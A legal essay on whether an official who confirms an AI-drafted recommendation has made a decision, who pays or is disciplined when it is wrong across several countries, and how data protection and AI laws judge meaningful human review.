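*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Federal Court of Australia, is the best-known judgment on whether an official must actually think in order to decide. It involved a template letter and no AI. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and the request went to Mr Celantano, an authorised officer in Hobart.

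Celantano discussed the debt with Pintarich and the accountant. He then keyed some details into a computer template and did not read the letter it generated before it went out. The letter said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already cancelled most of it and that the office could not decide the same request twice.

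All three judges read the letter much as Pintarich had, but two ruled against him. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest needed "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, because Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay but had not decided whether to cancel the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

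Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared this to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. In his view, the official has still made a decision, even if not the one they intended. Kerr also worried about agencies disowning letters that people and their banks had relied on. He thought the expectation that a decision involves human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

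The majority's view has some appeal, because a typing error should not count as an exercise of public power. But the two judges also thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often", which Kerr doubted even then. His doubt looks better founded now that offices use language models to draft text that busy officials may not read to the end.

A two-second click would probably satisfy the majority if the officer read the draft. Two seconds is long enough to read "Suggest Reject. Insurance expired", agree with it and press Enter. The officer has then reached a conclusion, even if hastily, and the letter expresses it. Celantano had spent far more time on his file, including two telephone conversations, but he had not considered the question that the letter appeared to answer. Under this test, the officer must have reached a conclusion about the application, and the time spent is only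 evidence of whether that happened.

An officer might press Enter forty times to clear a queue of draft refusals without reading them, intending to finish the files but having no view on any of them. The trial judge in *Pintarich* described deciding as turning one's attention to the application and the reasons given for it, and the majority relied on his findings. On that description, the forty refusals may not be decisions. That conclusion would be clearer if the officer believed that Enter only sent the drafts to a supervisor.

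If a refusal is not a decision, the application is still undecided. That might help the café owner, who could insist that the council look at the certificate. But the same rule would hurt an applicant who had received an approval, since the authority could declare that nobody had made it, much as the tax office did to Pintarich. Under Kerr's approach, both the approval and the refusal would count as decisions, and a court could still set either aside if the authority had made it improperly. That seems the better way to deal with careless confirmations, because it lets people rely on official letters without having to guess what an officer was thinking.

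Proving that an officer made no decision is also difficult. Pintarich lost because the officer testified that he had not decided about the interest, and the majority expected that a court would usually need evidence of that kind. An officer who clicked through a refusal has little reason to admit it. Sinclair, discussing data protection law, considers it "virtually impossible" for a claimant to disprove an authority's statement that a human meaningfully oversaw a decision, because the authority holds nearly all the information. A claimant disputing whether the officer decided anything would face the same imbalance, unless the council keeps a log like the one showing that the café's certificate was not opened.

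### An officer who cannot say no

To adopt the draft, the officer must also be free to reject it. In Australia's aged care system, human assessors collect information about an older person's needs, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool uses it to set a funding level. The tool became compulsory in November 2025, and assessors could not override it, even when it gave someone whose health had worsened less support than before, according to iTnews. By March 2026, the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Ageing Australia, an industry body, reports that the government has since announced legislation to allow human intervention when a result is "clearly incorrect".

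An assessor in that position supplies the facts, but the program produces the conclusion. Human involvement alone is a weak reason to call the result the assessor's own decision. Brennan and colleagues make the same point about a planned NDIS assessment tool, writing that a human "reduces automation only if the human has real power over the outcome". The new exception for clear errors is an improvement, but the assessor must still accept a result that is probably wrong if the error is not obvious.

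Most pressure on officers is less absolute. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a Nevada plan for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with a draft signs it. If the referee disagrees and revises it, the department investigates the discrepancy. The referee is legally free to disagree, so a signed ruling is the referee's own decision, even though agreeing is much less trouble, as with the café officer's override menu.

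Pasquale argues that officials should have a duty to think about each case themselves, and relies on another Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*. Before deciding whether to protect a site that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, a minister had to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that the minister had "to apply his own mind to the issues raised by these documents". Justice Kiefel added that someone who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view" of the representations. An officer who reads only an AI draft is in much the same position.

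The statute in *Tickner* gave the duty to the minister personally, so the case does not establish that every licensing officer must read every page. Many officials may lawfully work from summaries. The case is more useful for separating two questions that the argument from adoption tends to treat as one: whether an official made a decision, and whether the official first did what the statute required. The complaint was that the minister had not met the statute's requirements before deciding, and it did not depend on doubting that he had made a decision.

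The café's council is in a similar position if the officer read the draft and meant to refuse. The confirmation gives the refusal a lawful source of authority, provided the director's authorisation was valid, and the council needs no special law about computers. But the council still has to defend how the officer reached the refusal. The owner can point out that the certificate was valid and that nobody opened it, and ask a court to decide whether the officer followed the recommendation instead of exercising their own judgement. Whether anyone owes the owner money or should face discipline is a separate matter.

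## Who pays and who can be punished when a confirmed decision is wrong

An officer who confirms an AI recommendation remains legally liable for the decision. In Britain, the United States, Germany and China, no general rule excuses an official because software proposed the outcome. But officers seldom pay damages themselves, either because the law directs the claim at the public authority or because it requires more serious fault than confirming a recommendation too quickly. They are more likely to be disciplined at work. Some applicants who lose money through a wrong decision receive no compensation.

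Having followed the software can help an officer or hurt them, depending on the proceedings:

| Consequence | Fault that the law usually requires | Effect of having followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The authority pays damages | Germany: ordinary negligence. Britain: negligence, plus a duty of care to the applicant. China: an unlawful act that the compensation statute covers. United States: often a breach of constitutional rights | Little, since an authority answers for how its staff use its software |
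| The officer pays damages | Usually intent, gross negligence or knowing illegality. United States: breach of a clearly established right | Usually helps, because it suggests an honest mistake. Hurts an officer who knew the software was unreliable |
| The employer disciplines the officer | A breach of workplace rules, even if nobody lost money | Helps if the rules told staff to rely on the software. Hurts if they required a check that the officer skipped |
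| A prosecutor charges the officer | Wilful misconduct or, in China, also serious neglect that causes heavy losses | Usually helps, but is no defence for an officer who knew the draft was wrong |

### Britain: careless refusals that nobody pays for

Under English law, an employer generally has to pay for civil wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. This is called vicarious liability. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, confirmed in a legal statement on AI harms that it extends to staff who use AI negligently. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that an organisation cannot be vicariously liable for the AI tool itself, because a tool cannot commit a legal wrong. The applicant therefore has to identify a person who was careless.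 This might be the officer who didn't open the certificate, or whoever chose, tested or supervised the software.

Identifying a careless person is often not enough to win in negligence, because the applicant must also show that this person or the authority owed them a duty of care. In *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that public authorities owe such duties on the same principles as private individuals, and that a statutory power to help somebody does not by itself create one. Courts are especially cautious when the claimant has lost only money, with no injury or damaged property. They usually look for a defendant who took on responsibility towards the claimant, as an accountant does towards a client. In *Mohammed v Home Office* (2011), the Court of Appeal rejected negligence claims by migrants who blamed official errors for delays in their permission to stay.

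This limits vicarious liability too. If the officer owed the applicant no duty, the officer committed no civil wrong for which the employer could be liable. The applicant still bears the loss, even if the officer did the job badly and the court cancels the decision.

The main claim over an officer's own conduct is misfeasance in public office, which the House of Lords defined in *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2000). The officer must have used public power intending to harm someone, or have known that the act was unlawful and would probably cause harm. Reckless indifference counts as knowledge only if the officer actually saw the risk and went ahead anyway, so even serious carelessness is not enough.

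That test gives strong protection to an honest officer who trusts the draft. The protection is weaker if the council has warned staff that its software misreads one insurer's certificates, and an officer who remembers the warning confirms a refusal based on such a certificate without checking it. Even then, the claimant would have to prove what the officer was thinking, and the council may also be vicariously liable, so it would probably pay.

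An employer that pays for an employee's negligence can in theory recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this against a lorry driver in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), but employers and insurers rarely use the right. Prosecution is also rare. The common-law offence of misconduct in public office requires wilful neglect or wilful misconduct serious enough to abuse the public's trust. A government bill introduced in September 2025 proposed replacing it with statutory offences, which are also aimed at serious wrongdoing rather than mistakes such as a clerk missing a date.

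### Germany: the state pays first

German law is more favourable to the applicant. Under Section 839 of the Civil Code, an official who intentionally or negligently breaches a duty owed to a citizen must compensate that citizen, but Article 34 of the constitution transfers this liability to the public authority. The citizen can sue the authority, but not the official personally, over an exercise of public power. The authority can reclaim the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence. Gross negligence roughly means ignoring what should have been obvious to anyone doing the job.

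An officer who missed one misread date among hundreds of files was probably negligent in the ordinary sense, so the state pays rather than the officer. An officer who confirmed forty refusals in a row without opening a document, after training that told them to check, is more likely to have been grossly negligent. The authority could use the log to help prove this. But if the log also shows that managers allowed one minute per file, the officer has a strong counterargument.

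Because the claim depends on an official's fault, it can help the applicant that an officer confirmed the decision. If software makes the whole decision, the applicant may have to show that somebody configured or supervised it negligently, and the authority or its supplier will hold most of the evidence. Fault is much easier to find when an officer was supposed to open a certificate and did not.

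### China: Futian's guardians

China's State Compensation Law uses a similar threshold. The state pays for certain unlawful official acts, and the agency must then order staff who acted with intent or gross negligence to bear some or all of the cost. Officials also face discipline, and dereliction of duty that causes heavy losses is a crime.

Shenzhen's Futian district calls the supervisor who must answer for each AI system a guardian, the word Chinese law also uses for a child's guardian. Gao Zeng, deputy director of the district's government data bureau, said at the launch in February 2025 that the guardian also oversees how the system runs, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’*. Human Resources Online's *Shenzhen Futian launches its first cohort of 70 DeepSeek-powered AI ‘employees’* quotes him saying the supervisor "assumes full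 responsibility for their actions".

The rules give the guardian some help. In replies to public comments on the draft, Futian's human resources bureau said that each department must regularly assess the quality of its AI's work and use the results to decide whether to keep the AI. Departments must also maintain the software and train the people who use or manage it. The rules limit each system to a preset range of tasks and provide for staff to step in when it behaves abnormally, stopping the service if necessary. Both departments and guardians have duties on data security and emergencies.

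The consequences for a guardian are much less clear. "Full responsibility" sounds like liability without fault, but Gao named no penalty, and the scheme had no record of enforcement when he spoke. The phrase more plausibly means discipline, since a district's rule should not be able to lower the national threshold for making an official repay compensation.

A guardian's job also differs from a confirming officer's, because the guardian answers for a system that may review thousands of applications and the officer answers for one application at a time. If the system misreads a hygiene permit and an officer accepts the result, both may be at fault, the guardian for leaving a known defect in place and the officer for not opening the permit. Gao's formula gives the guardian all the responsibility, which would be hard on a guardian who had reported the defect and hoped officers would watch for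 it.

### The United States and the MiDAS lawsuits

American claimants usually have to overcome two immunities. Under sovereign immunity, a state generally does not pay damages unless it has agreed to be sued. Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, allows claims against people who violate federal rights while using state power, but the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that a state is not a "person" under this law. Officials do count as persons, but qualified immunity protects them unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. An official's carelessness alone does not violate the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair procedure before the government takes someone's property.

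Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, led to long lawsuits against officials and the state. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made fraud findings by itself. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an early appeal, states that no human took part. The software sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire and treated certain answers, or no answer, as fraud.

MiDAS also averaged people's income over each quarter. A dissenting judge later gave the example of a woman who receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would count $100 of that in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those in January, and flag her for possibly hiding income.

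In March 2017 a group of claimants sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors in federal court. The case is known as *Cahoo*, after one of the claimants, Patti Jo Cahoo. In 2019 the federal appeals court allowed only the due process claim to continue. The court reasoned that, on the facts the claimants alleged, any reasonable official would have known that the state could not stop people's benefits without warning or a hearing, and that using a new computer system made no difference.

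By 2021 the trial judge in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, was considering claims against five officials. Debra Singleton ran the unit that collected the debts, so her staff spoke to the people MiDAS had accused. She had no part in the fraud findings and no power to stop collection, and the judge dismissed the claim against her. He also dismissed the claims against two other managers who had not approved the disputed policies or forms.

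That left Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey. Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014, when most of the system was already running. She had the final say over its forms, which carried her name under "authorized by". She said she had been unaware of any problems, but she turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the software's decision trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The judge denied them both immunity.

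The appeals court reversed that ruling in June 2023, by two votes to one. By then the claimants had failed to get the case certified as a class action for everyone affected, so the court considered only four people's circumstances. The majority opinion, in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, focused on when the state took their money. None of the four had lost benefits that she was still receiving, and each had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took her money. No earlier case clearly established that this procedure was inadequate, so both officials had immunity. The judges did not decide whether the notices had been constitutional.

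The majority wrote that it made no sense to let a program make fraud findings that require judging a person's intent, but that they would have ruled the same way if agency staff had run the whole process. The dissenting judge wrote that the two officials appeared "to argue their incompetence as an excuse", and she would have let a jury hear the case.

The contractors could not rely on the officials' immunity ruling. In 2021 the trial judge found enough evidence that two of them, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, helped cause the harm. He also rejected their argument that private companies could not face a constitutional claim of this kind. Muyskens (2024), in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, reports that a group of Michigan claimants dropped their suit against the system's contractors in January 2024 after a settlement. The settlement almost certainly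 ended *Cahoo*. After nearly seven years, no court had ordered any official to pay.

Claimants had more success suing the state. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and it later took his tax refund. In September 2015 it admitted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. Bauserman and others sued the agency in state court under the Michigan constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of the constitution when no other adequate remedy exists. Under the ruling, the state is liable for such breaches by its agents whether or not they were following official policy.

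Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that if the state violates constitutional rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", as quoted in the Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). Governmental immunity is no defence to such claims in Michigan, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. This is unusually generous to claimants by American standards. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts it with a US Supreme Court ruling of the same year that almost ended similar claims under the federal constitution.

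Three months later the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. It covered only people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, because the others had missed a deadline. According to AI Standard of Care, an anonymous website, about 3,206 people received payments and the lawyers' fees were about $6.6 million. If those figures are right, the average payment after those fees was roughly $4,200.

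MiDAS had no confirming officer, so neither case decided what such an officer would owe. But the officials' immunity did not depend on the absence of human review, and an officer who had approved the same findings without checking them could have raised the same defence. Even American officials who lose such cases rarely pay the damages themselves. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that governments had paid 99.98 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against police in 81 jurisdictions. The study covered only police, but there is little reason to expect public employers to treat benefit clerks more harshly.

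### Robodebt: large payments and few penalties

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much the same arithmetic as MiDAS. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Anyone who worked only part of the year could appear to have hidden income. Sheehy and Ng report in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that over 450,000 people had wrong or inflated debts.

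Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payroll records. From 2016 the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left people to disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If someone did not reply, the system could calculate a debt from the average without an officer examining the case. Later versions brought back some staff checks, but checking the arithmetic could not have helped much, because the law did not allow the department to base a debt on averages alone.

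The Australian government repaid about A$751 million that it had collected under the Robodebt scheme. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of a further A$112 million. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. A royal commission then uncovered evidence of what senior officials had known about doubts over the scheme's legality. The claimants' lawyers went back to court alleging misfeasance in public office, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Because the claim settled, no court ruled on the misfeasance allegation.

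The consequences for individual officials were much smaller. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had broken the official code of conduct 97 times. It named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, but could not penalise them because they had already left the public service. Officials who were still employed received penalties such as demotions, fines and reprimands. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

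Inquiries placed most of the blame for Robodebt on people near the top. They uncovered internal legal advice that a private claimant could not have obtained at reasonable cost. The outcome also shows that misfeasance is worth alleging even though it is hard to prove, because the government had a strong reason to settle once there were documents about what officials knew.

### What the software supplier owes

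An authority that pays for a wrong decision may want its supplier to share the cost. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that existing English law can handle most such disputes, and that the contract will usually decide how the companies and authorities divide the loss. Where no contract applies, the question is normally negligence. A company that builds a tool for reading insurance certificates is more likely to be liable than the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, who could not easily foresee or test that use.

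Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Requiring an officer to confirm the system's recommendations can therefore move liability from the supplier to the authority. The supplier can argue that it sold a tool for making suggestions and that the authority's employee made the mistake by accepting one. A contract that requires the authority to verify every output strengthens this argument, even if the supplier advertised the product as a way to save staff time.

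The authority cannot always avoid liability by blaming the supplier, because English law recognises some duties that an organisation cannot hand over to a contractor. In the taskforce's example, described by Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, a hospital trust buys a defective diagnostic tool that harms a patient. The trust must compensate the patient and can then seek a contribution from the developer. But such duties are rare and arise in places like prisons, schools and care homes, so a licensing office probably doesn't have one.

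Liability without fault is of little help to the applicant. Britain's product liability statute applies mainly when AI is part of a physical product, so it would not normally cover a program that reads certificates. If no one is at fault, the taskforce says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which in this case is on the applicant.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is not binding, but the High Court adopted much of the taskforce's 2019 statement on cryptoassets within weeks of its publication. The AI statement covers only harm that nobody intended, so it leaves out misfeasance.

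### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to be wrongly held accountable, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation. Public attention focused much more on the pilots' errors than on the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

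She argues that automation takes control away from operators but leaves them visibly in charge. When something fails, investigators and the public look for a person who could have prevented it, and identify the operator. The organisation can then replace or retrain that person and keep the system. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) add in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that human oversight can in this way end up protecting a faulty system instead of the public.

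Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures of human oversight into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures. The café's refusal involves at least the first four. The software put a date in the wrong field, the supervisor allowed one minute per file, the screen highlighted "Confirm", and the officer didn't open the certificate. An inquiry that examined only the officer's failure would leave the other three in place for the next applicant.

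They also identify a trade-off. When a person and a machine pass a case back and forth, outsiders can see more of how the result came about, but it is harder to say who was responsible for it than when a person only approves the result at the end. Governments that want a clearly responsible person for each decision may therefore prefer final approval, even though it gives that person the least influence over the result.

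Elish's theory fits some cases and not others. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the woman in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. That fits the theory closely, although she had been looking away from the road. In Michigan, by contrast, the judge dismissed the claims against the manager closest to the claimants because she had no control over the fraud findings. Neither MiDAS nor Robodebt is a fair test of the theory, since both had largely removed the officer who might have been blamed.

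The best reply to Elish is that a person who is personally answerable has a reason to check. If nobody is, everyone can assume that another team tested the software, and the result may resemble Michigan's, where the public paid rather than any official. A guardian in Futian who expects to answer for errors has good reason to demand test results and to refuse to put a bad system into use. On this view, reducing mistakes justifies occasionally treating an officer unfairly.

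The threat of punishment works on people who can act on the errors they find. Someone who can pause the software, or send it back to the supplier, will do so more readily if its errors could end their career. Threatening an officer who has a minute per file and no control over the queue frightens them without giving them more time to check. It could even make officers follow the software more, because an officer who accepts a wrong draft has made the same mistake as the system and probably many colleagues, while one who wrongly overrides a correct draft is alone. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that English professionals may one day be negligent for failing to use AI that a competent colleague would have used, which gives a nervous officer another reason to follow the software.

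An authority can keep most of the incentive to check and avoid much of the unfairness by punishing officers for skipping checks they had the time and power to make, rather than for every wrong result. Whoever set the time limit should answer for the files that nobody could have checked within it.

### The café's lost summer

Suppose the council's mistake costs the café owner 8,000 in profit, in whatever the local currency is, before the council corrects it.

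In England the owner will probably recover nothing in court, because the loss is purely financial and a council does not normally take on responsibility for an applicant's income by processing an application. An ombudsman could recommend a payment for poor administration, which does not require proof of negligence. A claim against the supplier is even less likely to succeed, since the supplier had no dealings with the owner. If the council owes the owner no damages, it has none to pass on to the supplier and can claim only for its own costs under the contract.

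A German owner has the best chance, because the officer's ordinary negligence is enough. But section 839 bars the claim if the owner carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss. An owner who reads that the insurance "expired on 1 March" and waits until September to object may get nothing.

An American city has neither a state's sovereign immunity nor an official's qualified immunity, but under section 1983 the city pays only when its own policy or custom caused the violation. The supervisor's one-minute rule contradicted the city's written rules, so the city would deny that the rule was policy. The owner would need evidence that senior managers knew about the rule and let it continue. The claim could also fail before that question arises, because if the city had discretion to refuse the licence, a new applicant may have had no property right for the constitution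 to protect.

In China, the compensation statute mainly covers direct losses, so an owner who proved the refusal unlawful would still struggle to recover lost profit. A Futian-style guardian might face discipline if the software had a history of misreading dates and the guardian had done nothing about it.

The officer is unlikely to have to pay the 8,000 in any of these countries. They confirmed a plausible draft in good faith, and missing one date is not malice and probably not gross negligence. They could still face discipline for breaking the council's written rules. A fair employer would treat the supervisor's one-minute limit as a strong excuse and turn to the supervisor, who broke the same rules with far greater effect. But the log records the officer's name, that they didn't open the certificate, and that they spent 31 seconds on the case. If the supervisor set the limit aloud at a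 team meeting, the officer will need colleagues who are willing to confirm it.

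## When data protection and AI laws count human review as meaningful

The log of the café's refusal, which records a 31-second check and an unopened certificate, could cause trouble for the council as well as the officer. Data protection law in the European Union and Britain has special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person was meaningfully involved. If the officer's check was meaningful, the council made an assisted decision and those rules do not apply. Otherwise, the council made a solely automated decision without realising it, and probably did not give the owner the rights that come with one.

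Under the original European rules, an authority whose decisions count as assisted rather than automated avoids a near-ban on automating important decisions, as well as specific duties to explain the software's logic and to let applicants demand human involvement. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, the ban gave organisations an incentive to build a significant human element into their decisions. That incentive is useful if the officer really checks, but an officer who only appears to check costs much less and brings the same legal benefit until somebody looks closely.

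These rules protect living individuals, not companies. If a limited company owned the café, most of the application would not be personal data and the rules would probably not help, so this section assumes that the owner trades in their own name.

### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", as quoted in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. The right applies if the decision has legal effects for the person, as refusing a licence does, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

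An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. A licensing office has no contract with applicants, and people who need a licence can't easily refuse consent, so in practice the office needs a law that authorises the automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make the exceptions clearer, but kept the word "solely".

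Read literally, the word "solely" would let an authority avoid Article 22 by having an official click to approve each automated decision. The EU's data protection regulators rejected this reading in guidelines that Shoosmiths quotes. Human involvement has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data.

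The café officer had the authority to override the recommendation, since the screen offered that option, and was competent enough, since the task only required reading an insurance certificate. The review fails to count as meaningful only because the officer did not look at the data. Authority and competence change little for a given member of staff, so a public body can document them once with a job description and a training certificate. Whether the officer considered the evidence can change from one file to the next and is much harder to document.

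Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes advice from the UK Information Commissioner's Office that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. The second condition is necessary because reviewers may agree often only because the software is good.

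The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, suggests a stricter approach in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it recommends "a presumption of automation by default", so that the organisation takes the same care as if the system were acting alone. The EDPS does not offer this as an interpretation of the law. It also identifies a weakness in the authority test, since officers may be free to override a recommendation but afraid of the consequences if it later proves right.

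### SCHUFA and "Suggest Reject"

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether a score can itself be an automated decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a large credit agency, supplied a poor assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

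The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not then have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know.

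"Suggest Reject" is closer to a decision than a credit score, because it states the outcome. If officers confirm nearly every proposed refusal, there is a strong argument that the authority draws strongly on the draft recommendation. Under Article 22, the automated decision would then have been made before the officer opened the file. The council would need a law authorising the automation, and the owner would be entitled to information about its logic. This would not change who made the refusal in administrative law, and the licensing director would remain responsible for it.

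In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the same court said that people must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. For the café owner, a proper explanation would show that the software mistook 1 March for the expiry date.

The council can reasonably reply that SCHUFA involved two organisations and the gap in protection arose between them. A council that runs its own software has all the information and cannot send the owner elsewhere, so the court's reasoning is less compelling for an in-house system, though it still fits one run by an outside company or another agency. But the owner would face a different gap in protection if a careless confirmation were enough to remove the right to an explanation.

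"Draws strongly" is also ambiguous. Suppose an officer opens every certificate and agrees with 98 per cent of the drafts because 98 per cent are correct. That officer relies on the certificates, but the agreement figures would look the same if the officer relied on the software. A better test would be whether the officer would probably have noticed a wrong draft. The judgment does not set that test, so an authority with accurate software and careful staff has some reason to worry about its agreement figures.

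Austrian courts have considered this point in a case about the public employment service, which developed an algorithm that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorts them into groups. An adviser makes the final choice. Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's highest administrative court sent the case back to a lower court to examine how far the algorithm's result determined what advisers did. In September 2025 the lower court accepted that the process was not solely automated. Shoosmiths lists the controls that counted in the service's favour, including training advisers to assess cases independently, routinely checking results, keeping records, discussing results with the people concerned and giving them a right to independent review. A public authority can therefore still use an algorithm to assist decisions after SCHUFA without those decisions counting as solely automated, but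 the Austrian service needed much more than a step where an adviser confirms the result.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply AI systems and on the organisations that use them. Its main rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems. Most of the Act's duties still apply when a person makes the final decision, so an authority has less to gain by describing its process as assisted rather than automated.

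Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Unusually for a statute, Article 14 also names a psychological bias, saying overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system makes recommendations. But awareness is a fairly weak remedy, because an officer who has attended a course on automation bias will still see the system's finding, "expired on 1 March", before seeing the certificate.

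Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. In the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, it must generally also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. An asylum applicant would have to receive that notice even if an officer reviewed the whole application.

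Whether a "Suggest Reject" system is high-risk depends on its use. Annex III includes systems that help authorities assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. It does not list permission to put tables on a pavement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mentions in its introduction tools that score applications for "various types of public permits or licences" as an example of "other AI systems", in contrast to high-risk ones. The café's software is therefore probably outside Articles 14 and 26, although the example comes from a passage about detecting bias and does not settle the classification.

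The same amendment postponed the oversight duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A visa office that installs a recommendation tool in 2026 and does not significantly change its design may therefore have more than three years before these duties apply. Article 22 of the GDPR covers it in the meantime.

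Chiodo and colleagues criticise both Article 22 and Article 14 for taking too simple a view of human review. They distinguish three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, a person can only let the machine's result through or stop it.
- In endpoint action, the machine does its work and then hands over to a person, who makes the final choice.
- In involved interaction, the person and the machine exchange work several times, and the person's answers affect what the machine does next.

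Choosing between "Confirm" and "Override" on a screen is endpoint action if the officer can really change the outcome. If an override only sends the case back through the same software, the review is closer to trivial monitoring. The legal tests mostly concern the reviewer's qualities and powers, so a well-trained officer could satisfy much of the wording even though the software has already chosen which facts matter. This is a good criticism of the tests, but requiring involved interaction for every café licence would be excessive.

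### Britain: a reviewer or a set of safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". One factor to consider is how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The police have a parallel rule in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act. It uses the same test of human involvement but covers legal effects only when they are adverse.

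The larger change is to the rules that apply when human review fails the test. The ICO describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Article 22B keeps strict limits only for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. For other data, an authority may automate a significant decision if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

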